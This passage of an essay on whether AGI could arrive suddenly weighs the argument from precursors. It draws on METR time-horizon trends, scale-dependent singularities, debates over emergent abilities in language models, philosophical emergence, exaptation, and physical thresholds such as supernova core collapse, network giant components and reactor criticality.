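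Lewis's argument is strong against anyone who infers the size of a leap directly from a graph, but weaker against claims about the tasks themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different treatments of the human times. A plausible error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The finding that the length of METR-style tasks AI can do keeps doubling is therefore fairly solid, whatever it implies about capability in general.

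### Singularities that come from the scale

A singularity can also result from the scale of measurement. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, a term becomes infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates, whereas the singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord applies their terms to AI, calling a singularity "coordinate" if it disappears on a better scale and "essential" if it remains.

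Ord's example uses the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. In it, an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. It fails once in 10 tasks at first and once in 100 after nine years. After t years, the average number of tasks per failure is 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola with a singularity at ten years. This average, A, satisfies dA/dt = kA², the equation that gave the one-year singularity in the earlier table. But in the tenth year the system's score only rises from 99% to 100%, the same gain as in every other year.

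In Ord's view, METR's horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the benchmark's kind of task at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Other changes of scale leave a singularity where it was. When a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so the logarithm of the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) also becomes infinite at t = 1. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other, and shows that if one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time. Tasks per failure and percentage correct are not similar, because a percentage correct cannot exceed 100.

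Whether growth counts as super-exponential depends more on the scale. The logarithm of the double exponential e^(e^t) is e^t, an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is t, a straight line. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. So a report of super-exponential progress in AI means little without the scale used to measure it.

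### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute in AI about scales of measurement concerned language models, which learn to predict text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, solved almost no arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), when their scores rose sharply.

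Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers with partial credit for near misses, the sudden rise became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. With similarly harsh rules, they also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks.

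The arithmetic behind the reply is simple. If a task has 20 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent, then the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 20 | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

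Someone who counts only finished tasks sees almost no progress until accuracy reaches about 0.90, and then a sharp rise. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains this way.

Real tasks do not follow the table exactly, because an AI agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the table implies. Kwa and colleagues name adaptation to mistakes as one of the main sources of longer horizons. Accuracy per step is also not the only valid scale. When it rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, the average number of steps per error rises twentyfold, from 5 to 100. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jump depends on the scoring rule, but this does not show that the smooth curve is the real one.

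### Jumps that survive smooth measures

Later work found some jumps that partial credit does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, the text-prediction error that training reduces. On several tests, models of different sizes stayed at chance level until their loss fell below roughly the same value, and then improved. The threshold remained when the team used continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

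Some of these thresholds may appear because models are unfamiliar with a test's format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same extra practice on task-relevant material before testing it. As the practice increased, the apparent emergence gradually disappeared.

Random variation between training runs can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. On some tasks, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The odds of learning the task rose smoothly with model size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could still have seen an abrupt jump.

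The clearest jumps occur within a single training run. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), Gopalani, Lubana and Hu trained a language-model architecture to fill in the missing entries of number grids that follow a hidden pattern. The loss levelled off and then dropped sharply, although the training procedure had not changed. Before the drop, the model copied its input; afterwards, it filled in the missing entries accurately. Because loss is a continuous measure, a scoring rule that gives no partial credit cannot explain the jump.

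These sudden changes also had a build-up. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small network that first memorised examples of modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) and much later, quite suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly. They analysed the network's internal workings and found that the mechanism for the general solution had been growing gradually well before the scores on new examples jumped. Gopalani and Hu reported in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) that a model's attention, the part that selects which inputs to combine, slowly improves while the loss barely moves. In both cases a precursor and an abrupt change in performance belong to the same process, contrary to step 2 of the argument from precursors. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so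 these results show that this can happen but not that AGI would arrive this way.

### Thresholds outside the laboratory

A jump can be real even if a finer measure smooths it out. A customer who orders a computer program has little use for 19 correct steps if the twentieth crashes it, so the all-or-nothing score is the sensible one for that customer. Changing the scale also doesn't change when a model first does a job well enough to replace the person doing it, as long as the new scale ranks the models in the same order.

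Such thresholds vary with the type of work. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could be transformative. This variation can make the overall effect more gradual. At 95% accuracy per step, an AI system would finish 77% of five-step tasks, 36% of twenty-step tasks and fewer than 1% of hundred-step tasks, so with steady improvement it would pass the thresholds for different kinds of work at different times. A sudden upheaval would require many thresholds to lie close together, or one to matter far more than the rest.

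The indices do not show where these thresholds are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because the test tasks are cleaner than most work and need less background knowledge. As Lewis summarises them, METR's studies of programmers in 2025 and 2026 found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats, while the horizon rose from about one hour to five. Coding agents then changed the way many programmers work, but the horizon stayed on its trend.

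*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The update also included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

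## Emergence, novelty and what counts as a precursor

Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Philosophers have also used the word in a stronger sense, for a property that does not follow from a system's parts even in principle. If AGI were emergent in that stronger sense, complete knowledge of its precursors would not explain it.

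A complex system, such as a cell, a brain or an economy, has many interacting parts, and its behaviour depends on how they are arranged as well as on what they are. In the loosest sense, an emergent property is one that the whole has and the parts lack. As the philosopher Jaegwon Kim notes in *Emergence* (2006), this definition would include the mass of a 1 kg bronze statue, since none of its parts has exactly that mass. The debate is about new kinds of property, such as being alive, which a mouse has and its molecules lack.

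### Strong emergence

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic account of strong emergence by contrasting a clock with silver chloride. He argued that someone who had never seen a clock could work out what it does from a description of its springs and wheels, using mechanics learned from other objects. But as far as anyone then knew, the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to make some and examine it.

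Broad argued that to explain any whole, one needs to know how its parts behave separately and by what law their behaviours combine. The first never implies the second. For example, knowing how fast each of two taps fills a tank doesn't tell you how fast they fill it together, because they may share a pipe. Mechanics has a general law of combination that covers clocks and everything else, but for silver chloride, Broad knew only "an unique and ultimate law" that applied to that one substance. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own and in other combinations.

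Broad thought that a thing's parts and their arrangement fix its emergent properties. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, for example, the result has the properties of silver chloride. On his view, the laws that govern silver and chlorine elsewhere are not sufficient to produce those properties, so there must be an extra law that first applies when the two combine. Only strong emergence would be novel in the sense that its causes are not sufficient under the existing laws. It would still have precursors, since the silver and chlorine came first, and it could happen slowly.

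Kim also discusses a more extreme idea, that two systems could be identical molecule for molecule and yet only one of them be a live mouse. The parts would then not even determine the outcome. Kim doubts that this should be called "emergence". If pain had no regular connection with any brain state, there would be no reason to say that it emerged from one state rather than another.

The early examples of emergence have not held up well. In *Emergence* (1921), C. Lloyd Morgan named life, mind and reflective thought as cases of something genuinely new. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) concludes that the early emergentists were wrong about various chemical and biological properties, though understandably so, because solid-state physics and molecular biology did not yet exist. According to Kim, a property loses its claim to strong emergence when scientists define it by what it does,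 find what does this at a lower level, and explain how. For instance, a gene is defined as whatever passes traits from parents to offspring, and biologists can explain how DNA does that.

Kim thinks conscious experience is the best remaining candidate for strong emergence, because nobody has managed to define what pain feels like by what pain does. But Kim also thinks engineers have arguably already built devices that perceive, infer and reason. AGI is usually defined by the tasks it can do, so it belongs with these abilities. It could therefore arrive without strong emergence, even if the question of machine consciousness stayed open.

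### Kim's exclusion argument and the replies

The main objection to strong emergence is Kim's causal exclusion argument. Suppose a pain emerges from a brain state P and causes fear, which emerges from another brain state, P*.

1. Fear appears whenever P* does, whatever happened earlier. So the pain can cause the fear only by causing P*.
2. The pain itself comes from P, and P guarantees it.
3. If P guarantees the pain and the pain guarantees P*, then P guarantees P*. So P already qualifies as a cause of P*.
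4. Either the pain adds nothing, or P* has two sufficient causes, and so does every other effect of this kind.

Kim finds constant double causation implausible. It would also do little for emergentists, who want emergent properties to make a difference of their own. A property that made no difference of its own could hardly mark a turning point in the history of the world.

In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Block (2003) asks whether Kim's argument would leave all causal power with the most basic particles, since genes and storms also depend on lower-level states. Kim can answer that a gene, on any given occasion, is identical with the DNA that does its work, and so has all the powers of that DNA. The argument then threatens only properties that cannot be reduced in this way.

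Another reply challenges the argument's assumptions. *Emerging from the Causal Drain* (Corry 2013) reports the common objection that the argument fails if "A caused B" means only that B would not have happened without A, although Kim claims that the argument works on that reading too. *Making room for emergence* (Zhok 2019) rejects the principle of causal closure, which says that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Without that principle, an emergentist can say that P leads to P* only because it brings the pain with it, under an extra law of nature. This position is consistent, but it requires matter in a brain to behave differently from what ordinary physics implies, and no experiment has found that it does.

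### Weak emergence

A system can behave in surprising ways without extra laws of nature. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defends an "innocent form of emergence". A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts, but one can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and repeating shapes. The rules and the five starting cells determine this outcome, but people learned it by running the program.

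The physicist Philip Anderson makes a similar point about science as a whole in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepts that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including minds and bodies, but denies that anyone could therefore reconstruct everything else from them. "Psychology is not applied biology", he writes. His main example is broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple things loses a symmetry that its laws have. The laws of physics treat all positions in space alike, for instance, but the atoms in a crystal settle into particular positions. A difference in quantity has become a difference in kind, as it does when water freezes or a star collapses.

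People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly can accept that it will have sufficient causes. Their view requires only weak emergence, in which every cause is present beforehand but the result can still surprise everyone. Weak emergence does not imply that a change will be fast, because a cellular automaton can produce surprising results very slowly.

### Three kinds of precursor

Even a strongly emergent property would have precursors, so what matters is which kind it has. Some precursors are only ingredients, as silver and chlorine are for silver chloride. Others are working parts that once served another use, such as crystallins, the clear proteins in the lens of the eye, which began as enzymes (Kauffman and Roli, 2021, *The world is not a theorem*). A precursor can also be a weaker version of the same thing. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*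 gives the example of the earliest known penguins, which already swam and could not fly, but had bodies less modified for swimming than those of later penguins.

The claim that nothing complex arises without precursors changes with the kind:

| Kind of precursor | What the claim then says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Every complex system consists of earlier materials | A system that came from nothing |
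| Parts that served another use | Some of its parts already did other work | A system whose working parts all formed for the first time with it |
| Weaker versions | Something earlier did the same thing less well | A function that nothing performed before, even badly |

The claim that new complex systems always have precursors is trivial if "precursors" means ingredients, since nobody who expects a sudden AGI thinks it will come without silicon or electricity. It becomes a strong claim about history if the precursors must be weaker versions of the same system. People can defend the claim in the first sense and then use it as if they had found weaker versions.

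### Feathers

Biologists use "exaptation" for a feature that now serves a use other than the one natural selection built it for, or for a useful feature that began as a by-product with no use. Gould and Vrba coined the term in *Exaptation* (1982), where they complained that their colleagues used "adaptation" both for features that selection had built for their present role and for any feature that now helps an organism, however it arose. They kept "adaptation" for the narrower sense.

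The standard example of exaptation is the feather. Live Science's *Exaptation* points out that the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly, so feathers must first have evolved for something else. Kauffman and Roli say they first regulated body temperature. If so, feathers were an adaptation for that use and later an exaptation for flight.

The older word for such a feature, "preadaptation", misleadingly suggests that evolution was preparing for flight. Selection could favour feathers in a flightless dinosaur for their warmth, but not because its distant descendants would fly. Gould and Vrba wrote that exaptations "originate randomly with respect to their effects" (quoted in hellog, 2015, a blog on the history of English).

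Why Evolution Is True considers the new word "exaptation" confusing and unnecessary. Selection kept reshaping wings after penguins changed from flying to swimming, so a penguin's wing is an adaptation built from an older structure, like most adaptations. The complaint about the word is fair, but the argument from precursors still depends on the distinction between a structure's earlier and later uses. An observer could have tracked feathers improving as insulation in flightless dinosaurs for millions of years without measuring flight ability.

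Repurposing also weakens step 2 of the argument, which says that what builds up gradually does not arrive as a discontinuity. A part that evolved slowly for one use can take on another almost at once, because it already exists. The new use may start out weak and improve slowly, as flight may have done, but the part's long history does not guarantee this.

### A test for the later cases

Whether something counts as a weaker version depends on how we describe the function. If a penguin's wing is for moving a bird through a fluid, its flying ancestors' wings already did that in air, but if it is for moving a bird through water, the ancestral wing may be only a part that had another use. Anyone who can choose the description afterwards can almost always find a weaker version.

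A fair test therefore starts by defining the function in terms that do not depend on the answer. The next step is to check whether anything earlier performed that function less well and, if so, how large the steps were between the earlier versions and the new one. If there were only ingredients or repurposed parts, the case counts against the strong claim. If there were weaker versions, the case supports that claim, but it supports a gradual arrival only if the steps were small and took a long time compared with the life of whatever has to respond. In the yearly growth sequence described earlier, for instance, 42 is a weaker version of 1806 but comes only a year before it.

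Today's AI models are weaker versions of AGI, so AGI passes the first part of this test. People disagree about how large and how fast the remaining steps will be.

### Prior adaptation, inside and outside

"Prior adaptation" can mean that earlier members of a new system's lineage changed in ways that made the system possible, or that its surroundings adjusted to it before it arrived. The lineage can change in this way without the surroundings adjusting in advance.

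The swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that many fish use to control their buoyancy, evolved from lungs, so it had a long history in its own lineage. In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, Van der Merwe discusses the theoretical biologist's example of a bacterium that could adapt to live inside a swim bladder. No bacterium could have done this before swim bladders existed, and the fish and bacteria could not have started to coevolve, changing in response to each other.

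A newcomer can also do harm before its surroundings adapt. Rats have as long an ancestry as any other mammal, but when a ship first brings them to a remote island, the ground-nesting birds there may never have met anything like them. Even a complete history of the rat's evolution would give no reason to think the birds were safe.

Similarly, a record of steadily improving AI models is evidence of adaptation in AGI's own lineage, but it does not show whether laws, schools and employers will have adjusted by the time AGI arrives. Makrehchi's historical examples do not show this either, because institutions may have adjusted to the printing press or nuclear weapons only after those technologies appeared.

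### Precursors found in hindsight

In *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, Bugbee (2007) retells Kauffman's comic story about Gertrude, an ugly squirrel with odd flaps of skin between her legs. When an owl attacks, Gertrude leaps from the tree with her legs spread, the flaps catch the air, and she glides to safety. The flaps had looked like a deformity, but after the leap a biologist would call them the precursor of a wing, even though the flaps themselves had not changed.

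People usually look for precursors after something has succeeded. They trace its ancestors and pass over the many other odd features that led nowhere, so the path looks more obvious than it was. Experiments that track bacteria as they evolve avoid part of this problem, because biologists keep records before they know the outcome. For most novelties, finding precursors later does not show that anyone could have foreseen the result. A change that nobody foresaw may still have been gradual.

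Kauffman thinks this limit on foresight is permanent. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue that evolution reveals only "after the fact" which features matter. Kauffman and Roli explain why using the example of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a paint tin, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. It can also short-circuit an electrical connection, but nobody could have used it for that in 1265. The uses of an object depend on what else exists, and nobody knows what will exist in a thousand years. Nor does one use imply another, so someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight cannot deduce from this that its corners would crack coconuts.

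The universe has not had time to try every possibility. There are about 10^260 possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. If every particle in the universe had made a new one at every shortest meaningful interval of time since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 10^140. What exists is therefore a tiny selection that depends on history, and Kauffman and Roli conclude that "we do not even know what can happen". They accept that biologists can explain a heart once hearts exist, but deny that anyone could have predicted one. They also claim that no mathematics based on set theory can model how new functions arise, and *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) adds that physics alone cannot explain the evolving biosphere.

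Bugbee objects that we can be unable to predict a system's path and still be able to specify its space of possibilities. Nobody can predict exactly when drops will fall from a chaotically dripping tap, but the answer will always be a list of times. Kauffman's argument from large numbers is open to the same objection. It starts from a model molecule with 100 magnets that each point up or down, and treats every set of arrangements as a possible property. A single sentence can describe all of these properties, even though there are too many for any computer in the universe to list.

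Bugbee also asks who decides which properties count. If a complete description needs only the position and motion of every particle, the possibilities can be specified in advance. They become impossible to list only when the description includes purposes such as "useful for gliding", and then the list depends on what the observer cares about. Kauffman and Roli reply that whoever chooses a description does so at a particular moment in history and cannot know which functions will matter later. Bugbee ultimately agrees with Kauffman that nobody can list every possible property, but argues for this from Charles Peirce's philosophy of continuity.

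Van der Merwe raises a different objection, arguing that something must limit what can evolve, since Kauffman presumably does not expect cannibal zombies. If fixed laws of nature set that limit, the possibilities are less open than Kauffman says, but without any limit, anything could happen.

Kauffman's modest claim holds up better against these objections than the sweeping one. Nobody can write a useful list of everything a part may one day do, even if a physicist could specify all the arrangements of its atoms. But forecasters don't always need such a list. An earlier, weaker version of an ability helps them far more than a part that is later put to a new use. If an animal already flies badly, it is easy to suggest that a descendant might fly well, whereas feathers that only keep an animal warm give little hint of flight.

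AGI differs from the feather in that Good and others described its function decades before anyone could build it. Forecasters can therefore ask how far present systems are from a stated goal, but they are much less able to list what people, or the machines themselves, would do with such an ability.

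## Supernovae and other sudden physical changes

Physics supplies the clearest cases of a long build-up that ends suddenly. A massive star burns for millions of years, and then its core collapses in about a second.

### From hydrogen to collapse

A star shines by nuclear fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. When a fuel runs out at the centre, the core contracts and heats up until the next fuel ignites, usually the ash of the one before. A star born with more than about eight times the Sun's mass can repeat this cycle until its core is iron. Woosley and Janka, in *The Physics of Core-Collapse Supernovae*, give these figures for a star of 15 solar masses:

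| Stage | Duration | Light (Sun = 1) | Neutrino losses (Sun = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 11 million years | 28,000 | 1,800 |
| Helium | 2 million years | 44,000 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 2,000 years | 72,000 | 370,000 |
| Neon | 8 months | 75,000 | 140 million |
| Oxygen | 2.6 years | 75,000 | 910 million |
| Silicon | 18 days | 75,000 | 130 billion |
| Collapse of the iron core | about 1 second | 75,000 | over 3.6 million billion |

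If the star's whole life lasted one year, carbon burning would take about 80 minutes, silicon burning an eighth of a second, and the collapse less than a ten-millionth of a second. Heavier stars burn faster, and *Neutrinos and nucleosynthesis of elements* (2023) gives several hundred years for carbon burning and a day or less for silicon burning.

The later stages are short because a very hot core produces huge numbers of neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost freely. They carry energy straight out of the star, so the core burns faster to make up the loss. These losses grow roughly as the ninth power of the temperature, according to *Massive Star Evolution Through the Ages*, so doubling the temperature raises them about 500-fold.

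Iron ends the sequence because fusing it releases no energy. The core then depends mainly on the pressure of its electrons, which resist close packing even when cold. If the core is squeezed to half its radius, it needs 16 times as much pressure to balance gravity. Slow-moving electrons would supply 32 times as much, so the core would spring back. But a heavier core is denser, and its electrons move faster. Electrons close to the speed of light supply only 16 times as much pressure, so squeezing the core no longer helps it resist gravity. The mass at which this happens is the Chandrasekhar limit, about 1.4 solar masses for a cold core and somewhat more for a hot one.

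The core approaches the limit gradually, as silicon burning in the shells around it adds more iron. Past the limit, the core collapses, and the collapse reinforces itself. Compression forces the electrons that were holding the core up into the nuclei, and the heat breaks iron back down into helium, which uses up energy. A core the size of the Earth falls inwards at about a quarter of the speed of light and becomes a ball about 30 km in radius.

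The inner core then rebounds and sends out a shock wave, which stalls within milliseconds. Neutrinos from the newly formed neutron star heat the matter behind the shock and can revive the shock. When Woosley and Janka wrote, simulations gave conflicting results on whether this heating would blow the star apart. *Core Collapse Supernova Modeling* (2026) reports that the modelling groups now agree that it can, although some stars fail to explode and instead become black holes.

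*Black holes as the end state of stellar evolution* (2023) describes a stellar core that is just below the critical mass when its silicon runs out. Another whole shell of silicon then has to burn, which takes the core well above that mass. Two nearly identical stars can therefore collapse with quite different cores, as Maxwell's idea of singular points would suggest.

### What an observer could see coming

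The star's surface shows little sign of the coming collapse. Between carbon burning and collapse, its light increases by about 4%, while its neutrino losses increase by a factor of about ten billion.

Some stars do flare up before they explode. In *Final Moments I*, Jacobson-Galán, Dessart and colleagues (2021) found that the star behind the supernova SN 2020tlf gave off extra light for about 130 days before it exploded. They suspect that the last stages of burning drove material off its surface. As of 2026, it was still the only ordinary hydrogen-rich supernova with a confirmed outburst beforehand, according to Sand, Subrayan and colleagues (2026) in *Nearby Supernova Science in the Era of High Cadence, Deep Time Domain Surveys*.

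Outbursts are more common before Type IIn supernovae, a rarer class in which the star explodes into dense gas it has already shed. *Probing the Nature of the Circumstellar Material Surrounding SN 2024ggi* (Géron, Leung and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey that found outbursts before more than half of these supernovae and another that found them before a quarter, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 69%.

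SN 2023ixf exploded in a nearby galaxy that several surveys had photographed for years, so there was a good chance of catching an outburst before the explosion. Dong, Sand and colleagues (2023) found none in *A comprehensive optical search for pre-explosion outbursts from the quiescent progenitor*. They would very probably have detected an outburst a tenth as bright as SN 2020tlf's if it had lasted more than 100 days. They could have missed a short one, and *SN2023ixf in Messier 101* (2023) adds that an outburst could have fallen in a gap in its own observations. The star was still changing before it exploded, since earlier images show that it had been losing extra mass in its final years and was wrapped in dust, according to *JWST Observations of SN 2023ixf II* (2025).

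Géron and colleagues also found no outburst in eight years of images of SN 2024ggi, and concluded that its star had probably shed gas steadily. Sand and colleagues expect the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory to be able to check about 150 ordinary hydrogen-rich supernovae a year for an outburst like SN 2020tlf's.

Neutrinos could give a more reliable alarm because they come directly from the core. In Japan, the KamLAND detector has been used to monitor for them since 2015 and Super-Kamiokande since 2021, with a joint alarm running since 2023. In *Development of an early warning method incorporating pre-supernova neutrino light curves*, Saito, Eizuka and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version of the alarm on simulated signals from a star of 15 solar masses about 490 light years away, which may be roughly Betelgeuse's distance. With no more than one false alarm a century, it gave between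 2.8 and 14.7 hours' warning, depending on the model of the star and on an unsettled property of neutrinos.

JUNO, a larger detector in China, began taking data in August 2025. *Real-time Monitoring for the Next Core-Collapse Supernova in JUNO* (2023) predicts 2.6 to 141 hours' warning for a star like Betelgeuse, if astronomers accept one false alarm a year. These alarms work only for nearby stars. *Combined Pre-Supernova Alert System with KamLAND and Super-Kamiokande* (2024) puts the joint Japanese system's range at about 1,700 light years, a small part of the galaxy. As of November 2025, no detector had picked up neutrinos from a star about to explode (*Upgrade of Super-Kamiokande with Gadolinium*, 2025).

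### A long build-up and a sudden onset

The star is a counterexample to step 2 of the argument from precursors, which says that what builds up gradually does not arrive as a discontinuity. The iron accumulated slowly and astronomers can explain every stage, yet the core then shrank about two-hundredfold in roughly a second. As with the hyperbola, there was no jump in the strict sense, but step 2 rules out very little if it excludes only strict jumps.

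The star also shows that a build-up need not involve adaptation, since selection did not shape its layers as it shaped feathers. The iron core is an ingredient of the supernova, not a weaker version of one.

This does not show that a sudden arrival of AGI is likely. To show that, someone would have to identify a threshold in AI development that works like the Chandrasekhar limit.

A defender can fairly object that an explosion is a destructive event, whereas the argument concerns new complex systems. It is easier to destroy something than to build something that works. The neutron star a supernova leaves behind is far simpler than a living cell, and the planets that form from the elements it scatters take much longer to appear. The supernova therefore does not show that complex organisation can appear suddenly.

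It does show that a general rule about build-ups cannot support step 2. Its defender needs to explain why complex systems in particular arrive slowly. One possible reason is that their many parts have to fit together, which only long trial and error can achieve. The arrival of a system is also an event, even if the system lasts for centuries. Two other cases involve systems that stay intact while their behaviour changes.

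### One link per node

If you join random pairs of a million points, called nodes, one link at a time, only small clusters form for a long while. When the nodes have an average of one link each, a giant component begins to form, a single cluster that holds a substantial share of the nodes. *The structure and function of complex networks* credits the discovery to Solomonoff and Rapoport and, independently, to Erdős and Rényi. Ray Solomonoff later imagined digital researchers doubling the speed of computers.

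To see why the threshold is at one, start at any node and follow its links outwards. Each node you reach leads on average to c new ones, where c is the average number of links per node. If c is below 1, the search soon dies out. If c is above 1, it can continue until it has reached a large part of the network. A node is outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it, which gives an equation for the component's share of the nodes, S:

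S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. For a million nodes, the theory gives roughly these sizes:

| Links added | Average links per node | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.5 | a few dozen nodes |
| 500,000 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| 550,000 | 1.1 | 176,000 |
| 693,000 | 1.39 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 797,000 |

The first 500,000 links produce a cluster with about 1% of the nodes, and the next 50,000, which are no different from the earlier ones, bring it to almost 18%.

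The change is less abrupt than the star's collapse. *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026) classes it as a continuous phase transition, because the giant component's share grows from zero without a jump. The rate of growth does change abruptly. In a very large network, the share stays at practically zero up to the threshold, then rises by about two percentage points for each extra 1% of links. Someone extrapolating from the first 400,000 links would not predict this rise. Some theories of the origin of life depend on a network of chemical reactions crossing a similar threshold.

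### The Chicago reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines the multiplication factor k as the number of neutrons produced in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, held k below 1, and the team raised k by withdrawing the rods.

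The factor k plays the same role as c in the network. With k at 0.99, a thousand neutrons fall to 366 after a hundred generations, and with k at 1.01 they grow to about 2,700. A smooth increase in k past 1 therefore turns a reaction that would die out into one that sustains itself.

According to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, k reached 1.0006 that afternoon and the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes. This was slow for a nuclear reaction. A neutron in such a pile typically lasts about a thousandth of a second, so growth of 0.06% per generation should have doubled the number in about a second.

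The difference comes from delayed neutrons. Most neutrons appear almost instantly when a nucleus splits, but about 0.65% come later, from fragments that first have to decay (*Nuclear fission* (2026)). *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (2012), a German text on reactor physics, puts the average delay at about 13 seconds. This adds an average of 0.085 seconds (0.65% of 13 seconds) to each generation. At a k of 1.0006, the doubling time is then about 100 seconds, close to Rhodes's figure.

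A second threshold lies just above the first, at about k = 1.0065, where the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) explains that beyond this threshold the number of neutrons would double in a small fraction of a second, as it must in a bomb. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) gives an example in which the power of a reactor without delayed neutrons increases about 20,000-fold in one second, much too fast for control rods.

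Less than 1% of the neutrons therefore controlled the speed of the whole reaction, but only while the reaction could not continue without them. Opponents of step 2 suggest that a single step that still needed a person might similarly limit the speed of AI research. The reactor shows that a feedback loop can work this way, though not that AI research does.

The reactor also answers part of the objection about events, because it is a lasting system made of parts that have to work together. With its rods in, the pile was a weaker version of the working reactor, with the same parts but less neutron multiplication. The steps in k between the two were tiny, so what a system does can change abruptly even when a series of weaker versions leads up to it in small steps.

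The change did not surprise Fermi, because his team had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and worked out when it would become self-sustaining. Below the threshold, each neutron that enters a pile leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so the team could tell from the rising neutron count how close the pile was to the threshold.

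### Warning signs and when they fail

Other systems may show similar warning signs even if nobody knows their equations. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. A lake that normally clears within days of a storm might start to take weeks.

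Slow recovery shows up in ordinary measurements. Suppose disturbances to a system at first decay at a rate of 1 per day, and this rate falls to 0.1. Random disturbances then accumulate because earlier ones take longer to fade, so the variance of the system's fluctuations rises tenfold. The correlation between one day's value and the next also rises, from 0.37 to 0.90.

Warning signs of a tipping point can appear late. In the standard model, the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to the tipping point, so a system three quarters of the way there still recovers at half its original rate. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. A large enough shock can also push a system past the tipping point while it is still recovering quickly from small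 shocks.

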